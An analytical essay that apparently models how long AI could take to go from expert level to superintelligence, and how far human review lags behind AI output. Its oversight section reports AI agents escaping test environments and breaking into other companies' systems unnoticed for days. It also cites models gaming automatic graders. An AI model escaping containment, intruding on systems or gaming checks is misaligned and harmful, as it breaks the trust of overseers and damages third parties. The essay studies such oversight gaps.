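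Even if Lambert is right, superintelligence could arrive before a new surgeon can be trained. If going from expert level to superintelligence would take 20 years at the old pace, it would take eight at a pace that levels off at 2.5 times as fast.

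## What could slow AI down near expert level

Several obstacles could slow AI down once it reaches expert level, even if it does most of its own research. Some would slow gains in capability and so delay superintelligence itself. Others would delay only its effects, so a superintelligent system could exist for years while hospitals, courts and building sites carried on much as before. A surgeon who starts training when AI reaches expert level will finish before superintelligence arrives only if obstacles of the first kind stretch the gap between expert level and superintelligence beyond 13 years.

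Most research on these obstacles is about whether AI progress could explode within months. An obstacle could prevent that and still be far too weak to hold progress back for 13 years.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers find out what works mainly by training models, which takes chips. Copies of an AI that does research could therefore come up with ideas much faster than a company could test them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the work would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. The copies also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. The article concludes that if the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a company should run no copies.

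Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. With constant elasticity of substitution (CES) and equal weights, the formula is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, K is compute and L is the labour of people and AI copies. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, output for a given amount of compute has a ceiling however much labour the company adds, much as in Amdahl's law.

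If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 2 / (1 + 0.1), or about 1.8, and a thousand times the labour gives just under 2. Unlimited AI labour could therefore at most double research output. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, with compute fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
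|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The elasticity matters little at first but a great deal later. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic would fit almost any row, so it is weak evidence about where the ceiling lies. But the ceiling could determine whether superintelligence arrives before the new surgeon finishes training. If going from expert level to superintelligence would take 50 years at the old pace, a ceiling of 2 would shorten that to 25 years, and a ceiling of 5.7 to about nine.

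The effect of extra labour also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour in research generally, because about 70% of research spending goes on labour. The Gemini researcher's guess that ten times the compute would give a fivefold gain implies roughly the reverse for AI research, with a weight of 0.7 for compute. With an elasticity of 1, a thousand times the labour would raise output about 126-fold under the first weighting but only eightfold under the second.

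### The dispute over the elasticity

Epoch AI argued that, at an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate from US manufacturing, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are too low for AI research. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. But in a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would get a sixfold gain just by making every researcher as good as its best one.

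Davidson also points out that manufacturing data measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. Clever researchers can design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the number of chips is.

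A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains don't produce more of those. Davidson responds that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. He expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The claim about the surgeon doesn't require progress nearly that fast.

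Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly measure the elasticity of substitution at AI companies, meaning how easily compute can replace researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the more easily it can replace researchers, the more a company should shift towards it. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

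A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needed more compute as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model used, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

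The data are too poor to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI labour can replace human labour in research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The compute needed to run each AI copy must also fall quickly enough for a fixed stock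 of chips to cover the growing number of AI tasks.

For both conditions, a score above 1 is enough. On past trends, the takeover of tasks scores 3.45 and the efficiency of the copies only 1.07. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Knowing the true elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty, while knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45%. The simulations leave out the compute that experiments need, so they don't resolve Epoch AI's objection.

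All these models hold compute fixed, which makes sense over months but not over 13 years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. A 1.2-gigawatt expansion in Abilene, Texas, was due to take two years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. If companies had to build one generation of sites after another, they could complete one or two generations in the time it takes to train an English solicitor, and two to six in the time it takes to train a surgeon.

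If chips for experiments are the limit, adding AI labour will not make a company's research much faster. If Anthropic ran a hundred times as many research agents next year, with a growing queue of untested ideas, and METR still found progress only twice as fast as before, that would point to a low ceiling on the speed-up from AI labour. A fourfold speed-up from AI labour alone would rule out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute with equal weights, because those values cap the speed-up at twofold.

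### Slow and noisy feedback

AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers can be checked. According to a researcher named Arora in Physics World, AI proof assistants may soon replace the people who grade a model's attempts at mathematics during training, because mathematical answers are so clearly true or false.

Feedback is slower and noisier in law, medicine and management. If a new version of a negotiating agent wins 55% of its disputes instead of 50%, the developer would need to try each version on about 1,600 disputes to be reasonably sure of the difference. Thousands of copies could handle all the disputes at once, but if each dispute takes two years to settle, the test still takes two years. Only six such tests, run one after another, would fit into the time it takes to train a surgeon.

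Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds the strongest version of this objection from three claims:

1. Models get good at what they practise, not at everything at once.
2. For most jobs, the internet contains writing about the work but no record of people doing it. Learning management from such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
3. Simulation can't fill the gap, because success depends on how customers, voters or opponents react, and nobody knows that until they do.

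Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed predicts that AI researchers shut in a data centre would raise test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure. As evidence, Reed reports that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. On this view, superintelligence outside coding cannot arrive until companies have used AI throughout the economy and learned from the results.

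Timothy B. Lee made a related argument in 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't get beyond it by reading 180 more, and Lee expected AI to level off near human ability on many tasks for the same reason. AI has since not leveled off near human ability in mathematics.

Genewein and colleagues think that what they call the evaluation problem, which they regard as unsolved, could stall recursive self-improvement. It applies even to tasks that a computer can mark. To keep improving, a system needs tests that measure general ability beyond the human level, where there are no human answers for comparison. A strong system also finds bugs in a test and learns to exploit them. Developers could automate the creation of tests, but the new tests may have the same flaws. They could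 also set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but these give feedback only rarely.

Patel answers the objection with measures of general progress that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A Forethought article on data bottlenecks adds that learning methods transfer well between fields, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, for example, but AlphaZero's method mastered both games. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore develop a method that learns as much from each example as a person does, and use it to learn other jobs from a few months of real data.

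In the same article, Forethought accepts that data will become a drag on progress. Developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself. Forethought expects this to lengthen each round of improvement, but still expects each round to be shorter than the one before. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes two-thirds as long as the previous one. Any number of rounds would then take less than three years in total. If every round took 50% longer, the total would still be under four and a half years, which is less than an English solicitor's training takes.

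The calculation depends on the handicap being the same in every round. If feedback gets harder to find the further AI moves beyond people, as the evaluation problem suggests, later rounds could get longer instead of shorter.

Even with a good learning method, an AI also has to wait for the events it needs to learn from. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compared a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but nobody would make it chief executive of Apple. Ord estimated that it would need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Copies can shorten that delay by pooling what they learn, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet, such as a future recession.

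This delay postpones superintelligence itself if the term means outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including running a large company. If the term means exceptional reasoning and speed of learning, the delay postpones only the effects.

Reed's argument would gain support if scores on checkable tests kept rising while results with real clients stayed flat, or if models improved at legal work only after companies had collected records of lawyers doing it. It would lose support if a model trained mainly on code and mathematics began completing the long legal tasks on which every model scored zero in SemiAnalysis's test.

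### Whether models can form new concepts

Models learn mostly from what people have written, so they may be limited to ideas that people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

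If the barrier is real, AI would have to form concepts from raw observations and check them against the physical world, which would happen at the speed of experiments rather than computation. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems might still reach superintelligence together.

The thought experiment sets a very high standard, since no team of scholars in 1680 would have reached general relativity in ten years either. The barrier prevents superintelligence only if human teams can form the new concepts a problem needs in the time allowed and AI can't. Patel proposes nearly the same experiment as a test of progress, asking how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Far too little text survives from before 1700 to run the experiment exactly as Genewein and colleagues describe, but developers could try smaller versions with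 a later cut-off and a more recent discovery.

Mathematics suggests that finding good new questions could be a bottleneck. Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that the statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would run out of time before reaching the interesting ones if it went through them one by one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without listing the bad ones, and Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can.

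Ord thinks that opening new fields matters even more than asking good questions. Someone could have explained curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took people about two thousand years to think of it. Developers have no good benchmark for either skill, so they have no obvious way to train a model in them. A new idea can also take up to a century to prove its worth, according to a discussion in Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

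OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came after Ord's August 2026 essay, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it was a proof that settled a question people had already asked. Patel's reply is that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. Many of the other mathematicians interviewed there expected AI to complement people, at least in the near future.

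New concepts could also slow AI research itself. Forethought argues that models understand today's methods well because they have read millions of explanations and programs that use them. When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, none of that material will exist for the new method, so the AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer. It can generate explanations and examples for later models, but this takes time and compute. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it.

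One sign of this barrier would be AI systems that keep solving problems people set but pose questions that don't interest experts. Another would be AI companies returning to older methods because their models couldn't work well with new ones.

### Trials, licences and liability

Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for the results of drug trials. Lee makes the same point with Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. When Lee raised this objection with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer would need less trial and error, because it could choose designs that work even if some of its assumptions are slightly wrong. That may be true of a molecule whose parts fit together predictably, but it is harder to believe of a medicine, since patients differ in ways no designer can control.

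Many of these obstacles delay the benefits of superintelligence without delaying superintelligence.

| Obstacle | What it holds up | Whether it delays superintelligence itself |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | new treatments | only where the system has to learn from the results |
| Construction of data centres and chip factories | more copies and larger training runs | yes |
| Professional licences | unsupervised practice | no |
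| Liability | decisions that no person answers for | no |
| Adoption by firms | productivity and changes to jobs | only if it cuts off money or data |

Licensing rules could restrict the use of a model that planned operations better than any team of surgeons, but they wouldn't make it less capable. Inference Magazine expects people to remain liable for what AI systems do, and therefore to manage teams of agents in many professions, which it compares to a promotion for everyone. Because of such limits, it forecast that AI would add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth, probably towards the lower end. That would be fast by historical standards but not explosive.

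### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Narayanan (2026) restated it in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will affect the economy in four stages, as earlier technologies did. Models gain abilities, companies turn those abilities into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations change. Narayanan still compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, but he expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

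The main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which didn't work. It took about 40 years to develop factories that supplied power wherever workers needed it and were laid out around the assembly line. Factories also had to change how they trained and hired people. Inference Magazine gives a similar timescale for the whole US economy, where electricity overtook steam in 1920, 38 years after the first commercial power station.

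Narayanan says the argument applies only if there is no sharp break from the past, such as a break caused by recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption of a technology also doesn't make it less capable. In the 1890s, factories were slow to use electricity, but the generators were no worse for it. Someone can therefore accept the whole account and still believe that superintelligence will arrive within 13 years of expert-level AI.

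Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, also think people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks because chance makes the outcomes unpredictable. They expect AI to do no better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly compares increasing intelligence to making a nearly round ball rounder.

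If this is right, AI can't reach superintelligence in such fields by any route. The test is whether AI forecasters clearly outperform the best human teams or only match them. Even if they are no more accurate, AI systems could outdo people by making far more forecasts in far less time.

Smith accepts that superintelligence in some form already exists and is struck by how little has changed. People still commute and work at computers for pay, and employment hasn't been seriously disrupted. But Smith is judging by how clever today's models are, which is a much lower standard than outperforming large groups of experts. The lack of change fits Narayanan's account of slow adoption, and also the simpler explanation that models still can't do most whole jobs. It therefore doesn't show how quickly the world would change if they could.

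### When slow adoption becomes a brake on capability

Slow adoption can delay superintelligence in two ways. Genewein and colleagues note that if progress depends mainly on ever more compute, the returns from AI have to justify the cost. Hospitals and law firms that take decades to adopt AI will pay for fewer data centres in the meantime. If Reed is right, models will also get less of the practice they need to master medicine and law.

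Progress from better algorithms would need much less money. Rivalry between companies and countries could also keep investment going when customers are slow to buy, although governments might deliberately slow development. Money doesn't appear to be running short yet, since Epoch AI's researchers projected that the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If it did, the first sign would probably be cancelled data centres. Large sites take two to five years to build, so models could keep improving for some time afterwards.

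## How much AI work people can check

Human reading speed is another input that a company can't increase by buying chips, so people read a smaller share of the work as the number of AI copies grows. Waiting for people to check everything would slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, but if the company doesn't wait, its staff will know less and less about what the agents are doing.

### The review sum

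A supervisor can estimate the share of the work that people read with one formula:

share reviewed = (reviewers × hours each × words read per hour) / words written

Suppose 10,000 agents each write 30 words a second for 88 hours, which is close to the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

1. Together the agents write 300,000 words a second.
2. In 88 hours, or 316,800 seconds, they write about 95 billion words.
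3. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words a day.
4. Reading everything once therefore takes about 790,000 reviewer-days, or some 3,200 working years.

About 240 people reading full-time would need 13 years, as long as it takes to train a surgeon, to read these four days of the agents' work. A company with 100 reviewers would read 0.05% of it while the agents were running.

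Keeping up with one such agent takes about 22 full-time reviewers, because it writes seven times as fast as a person reads and runs day and night. Real companies have far fewer reviewers per agent. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, including its sales staff, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). If all of them read for eight hours a day and the agents wrote nonstop at 30 words a second, they would read 0.8% of the output. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, so the true share could be several times higher, but it would still be small.

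Hiring is unlikely to close the gap. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic's headcount took 21 months to grow a little over fivefold.

### Checking without reading

This calculation assumes a person has to read every word, which greatly overstates the problem for checkable tasks. In the Navier–Stokes case, a computer checked every step of the final proof. People still had to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it to make sure the computer had checked the right theorem. Even if that took an expert a full week, reading 95 billion words would take about 160,000 times as long.

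People can also check some work by its results. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. An engineer can confirm the drop from an error log in minutes, without reading the fixes. But a fix that stopped the errors could also have created a security hole that the log doesn't record.

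Where nobody can test the result, reviewers can read a random sample. If they read a fraction *q* of the tasks and the agents made a serious error in *k* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Reading 1% of the tasks gives a 63% chance of finding at least one error if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. Sampling is therefore good for finding mistakes that an agent repeats, but it will probably miss a single disastrous decision.

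### When checking takes more skill than reading

For other kinds of work, this calculation overestimates how much people can check, because a reviewer can read a page in two minutes but need days to find out whether it is true. Some of the best evidence for this comes from computer security. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. Outside security firms then reproduce each suspected flaw, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. If a report is 500 words long and reproducing the flaw takes half a working day (both guesses), checking the report takes 120 times as long as reading it.

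A reviewer also needs knowledge that isn't in the report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude Mythos Preview gave to 27 published flaws with the ratings from independent scorers and the software's maintainers. The model's rating differed in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of the eight flaws it rated as critical was confirmed as critical.

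In one case the model described an attacker taking control of other users' work in a program called Temporal Server. The maintainers scored the flaw at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. Someone who didn't know how people install and run the program could have read the report several times without noticing this limitation.

Lawyers have a similar difficulty with a contract that lacks an important clause, because reading the text carefully won't reveal what is missing from it. The difficulty grows as AI moves past expert level. Reviewers who can't tell a good plan from a bad one could read all of the work and still not have checked it.

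### Security flaws waiting for a person

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search, so the queue is visible. The table compares Help Net Security's figures for May with the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws that Claude had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
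| Not reviewed by those firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Fixed by the software's maintainers | 97 | 629 |

In those 164 days, Claude found about 91 suspected flaws a day and the firms reviewed about 27. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without it. If Claude stopped searching today, the firms would still need nearly three years at their recent pace to review the remaining 28,000 or so.

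A second queue has formed because maintainers have to write and release the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of findings and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixed out of 5,087 reported. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

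Delays in fixing security flaws can lead to duplicate reports, even when nobody attacks. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 over the same period. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first.

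Garrity also offers a less alarming explanation for the queue, that many of the findings don't matter much. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic. Maintainers with limited time may reasonably leave minor flaws for later, but somebody has to check a flaw to know that it is minor.

In October Anthropic said that human capacity was holding it back and launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the findings themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. Both steps shift the checking to maintainers but don't reduce the amount of it.

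Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Curl is only one project, but the difference suggests that the firms may have received the most promising candidates. The security company Echo had already raised this concern about the May figures.

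### Code and research papers

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard. From July to September each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

If an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now, a careful reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to read one day's code. These line counts are hypothetical because Anthropic published only the ratio. Infobae also notes that the company doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. But unless engineers wrote very little in 2024, they can't be closely reading all the code they contribute now.

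Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity but a better measure of how much work it takes to review code, because a program twice as long as necessary takes about twice as long to read.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the code waits for review. When reviewers are scarce, work can pile up, as it has with the security flaws, or go through with a lighter check. A company that wants to release models quickly has a strong reason to choose the lighter check. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer, but by its own analysis, the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

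Academic conferences have fixed submission deadlines, so their queue of papers to review is easier to measure. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The committee of 99 researchers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee blames AI tools, which let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

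The STOC committee has 13 weeks between the submission deadline and its decisions. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50, up from 24 a year earlier. That is nearly four a week on top of a normal job, and a single paper can take an expert days to follow.

The committee responded by limiting authors to five papers each, submitted publicly under their own names, and requiring them to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work. Under STOC's instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Watching all the talks once would take about seven hours per committee member, far less than reading the papers. But the talk tests whether the author understands the result, so a paper with a correct and important proof could fail.

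Computer-checked proofs would be of limited help to the committee. They could settle whether a theorem is correct, but someone would still have to decide whether it was worth proving, and the committee worries mainly about the number of papers, their quality and whether authors can answer questions.

### How long it takes to notice a problem

The share of AI work that people read does not fully measure oversight, because a company that reads very little could still catch a dangerous act within minutes if it watched the right things. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that a better measure is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be.

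OpenAI did badly on this measure in July 2026, when its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the escape began around 9 July and the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Staff found evidence of the incident in OpenAI's own logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, nine or ten days after the escape began, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

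The volume of data seems to have been part of the cause. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

Anthropic took longer in at least one case. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three other companies, in incidents dating back to April, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026). Anthropic said it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched its logs in real time.

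A nine-day delay matters more with an agent than with a person, because the agent does much more in that time. At 30 words a second, an agent writes 1,800 words a minute, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of 380 words a minute for human thought, and it works 24 hours a day.

| Time before staff notice | What one agent writes | The same amount of human thinking, in working time |
|---|---|---|
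| 1 hour | 108,000 words | about 5 hours |
| 1 day | 2.6 million words | about 14 days |
| 9 days | 23 million words | about 6 months |
| 3 months | 230 million words | about 5 years |

The last column compares only speed. Agents waste a lot of words, and a person might reach the same result with fewer. Even if nine words in ten were useless, nine days of agent work would be worth more than two weeks of a person's. The OpenAI incident also involved many agents at once.

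Companies can also be slow to notice that overall AI progress is speeding up. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, warned that the data it uses to measure its models' progress arrive late, so it might detect a major acceleration only after it had happened. If the data arrived three months late and progress ran at twice the old pace, the models would improve as much as they used to in six months before anyone saw the figures. At ten times the old pace, they would improve as much as they used to in two and a half years.

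### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Oversight is nominal when people still approve the work but their approval no longer depends on what is in it. Cao calls engineers in this position "rubber stamps". Outsiders can look for this in a company's ordinary records, even if they can't judge the work themselves.

One sign that people aren't fully checking AI work is that they approve it faster than they could have read it. A 6,000-word report takes 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after two minutes has read at most a twelfth of it. That is worrying if the report is a treatment plan or a legal strategy, but harmless if an automatic test has already checked the work. Most software for managing code records when each change was submitted and approved, so companies could publish these times.

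Rising batch sizes are harder to spot because the number of approvals can stay the same. If an engineer approved ten changes a day in 2024 and still approves ten, but the total amount of code has grown 45-fold, each approval covers 45 times as much code on average. Large batches are also harder to reject, because a reviewer who doubts one fix in a batch of 800 has to either let it through or hold up the other 799.

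The clearest sign that a company can't fully check its AI's work is that outsiders find the errors first. Hugging Face contained the July break-in, called the FBI and wrote publicly about an attack by an AI agent before OpenAI realised that the agent was its own. A company's count of the errors its staff caught leaves out the ones they missed, so a more useful figure is the share of serious errors that outsiders reported first, and how that share changes from year to year. The share can also rise because a product has more users to find its faults.

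Records are useful even if staff read them late. While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed logs from earlier in the year and found other cases in which agents had escaped containment. One of Reuters' sources described these cases as limited and said none of the agents were thought to have left the company's network.

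## What to do when checking falls behind

When agents produce more work than people can check, a company or a government can find more reviewers, have AI review AI, give agents only the work that a computer can check, or slow AI development. Some of these options take much longer than others. A company can restrict its agents today, but training a new reviewer takes between five years (for an English solicitor) and 13 years (for an American surgeon).

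### More people to check the work

The outside firms that review the security flaws Claude finds would need more than three times their current capacity just to stop the queue from growing. Hiring security engineers away from other employers would leave those employers with fewer.

The supply of experts can grow faster in young fields. For *TASTE*, a study of how well models judge research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten experienced AI safety researchers who had worked in the field for between six months and four years. Anthropic's fellowship for people entering the field lasts four months. Newcomers usually already have a technical education, so their full training takes longer than these figures suggest, but it is still much shorter than a surgeon's.

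Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in the occupations where AI can do the most. According to Daily Maverick, Stanford researchers analysed payroll data for millions of US workers and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. In France, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 has fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, and by 8% in the least exposed. These figures don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

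A cut in hiring takes years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession has 90,000 members with 30-year careers, so it needs 3,000 new members a year, and employers cut their intake of graduates by a fifth. The profession stays the same size until the first smaller group would have qualified, two years later for English solicitors and four for American engineers. It then shrinks by 600 people a year, and ten years later it is 6,000 short, about 7%. The cut would hardly matter if superintelligence followed expert-level AI within three years, but it would matter more if that took a decade, and the profession would need another decade to recover.

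Young experts may also leave by choice. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a couple of months earlier. Almost all replied before OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, so the share could be higher now. But people who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and many who consider leaving will stay.

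### Reviewers who lose their skill

Experts who work with AI can lose skill within months, much faster than a cut in hiring takes effect. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

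The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so another change, such as in workload, may explain the result. If the effect is real, it is a problem for human oversight, because a reviewer's main job is to notice what the machine has missed.

Beginners who rely on AI may not acquire the skill in the first place. In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. The developers with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

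People who asked the assistant to explain things averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding to it averaged less than 40%. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a year later.

Airlines have faced a similar problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skill. A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some examinations without AI. It would lose the tool's help on those examinations but find out whether the doctors could still manage without it.

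### AI that checks AI

A company can start thousands of AI reviewers within a day, and they can read as fast as agents write. But it is hard to tell whether their verdicts are reliable, especially since copies of one model may make the same mistakes they are checking for.

Baig and colleagues tested this on proposals for AI safety research, which no computer can mark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and the ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For each pair, a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

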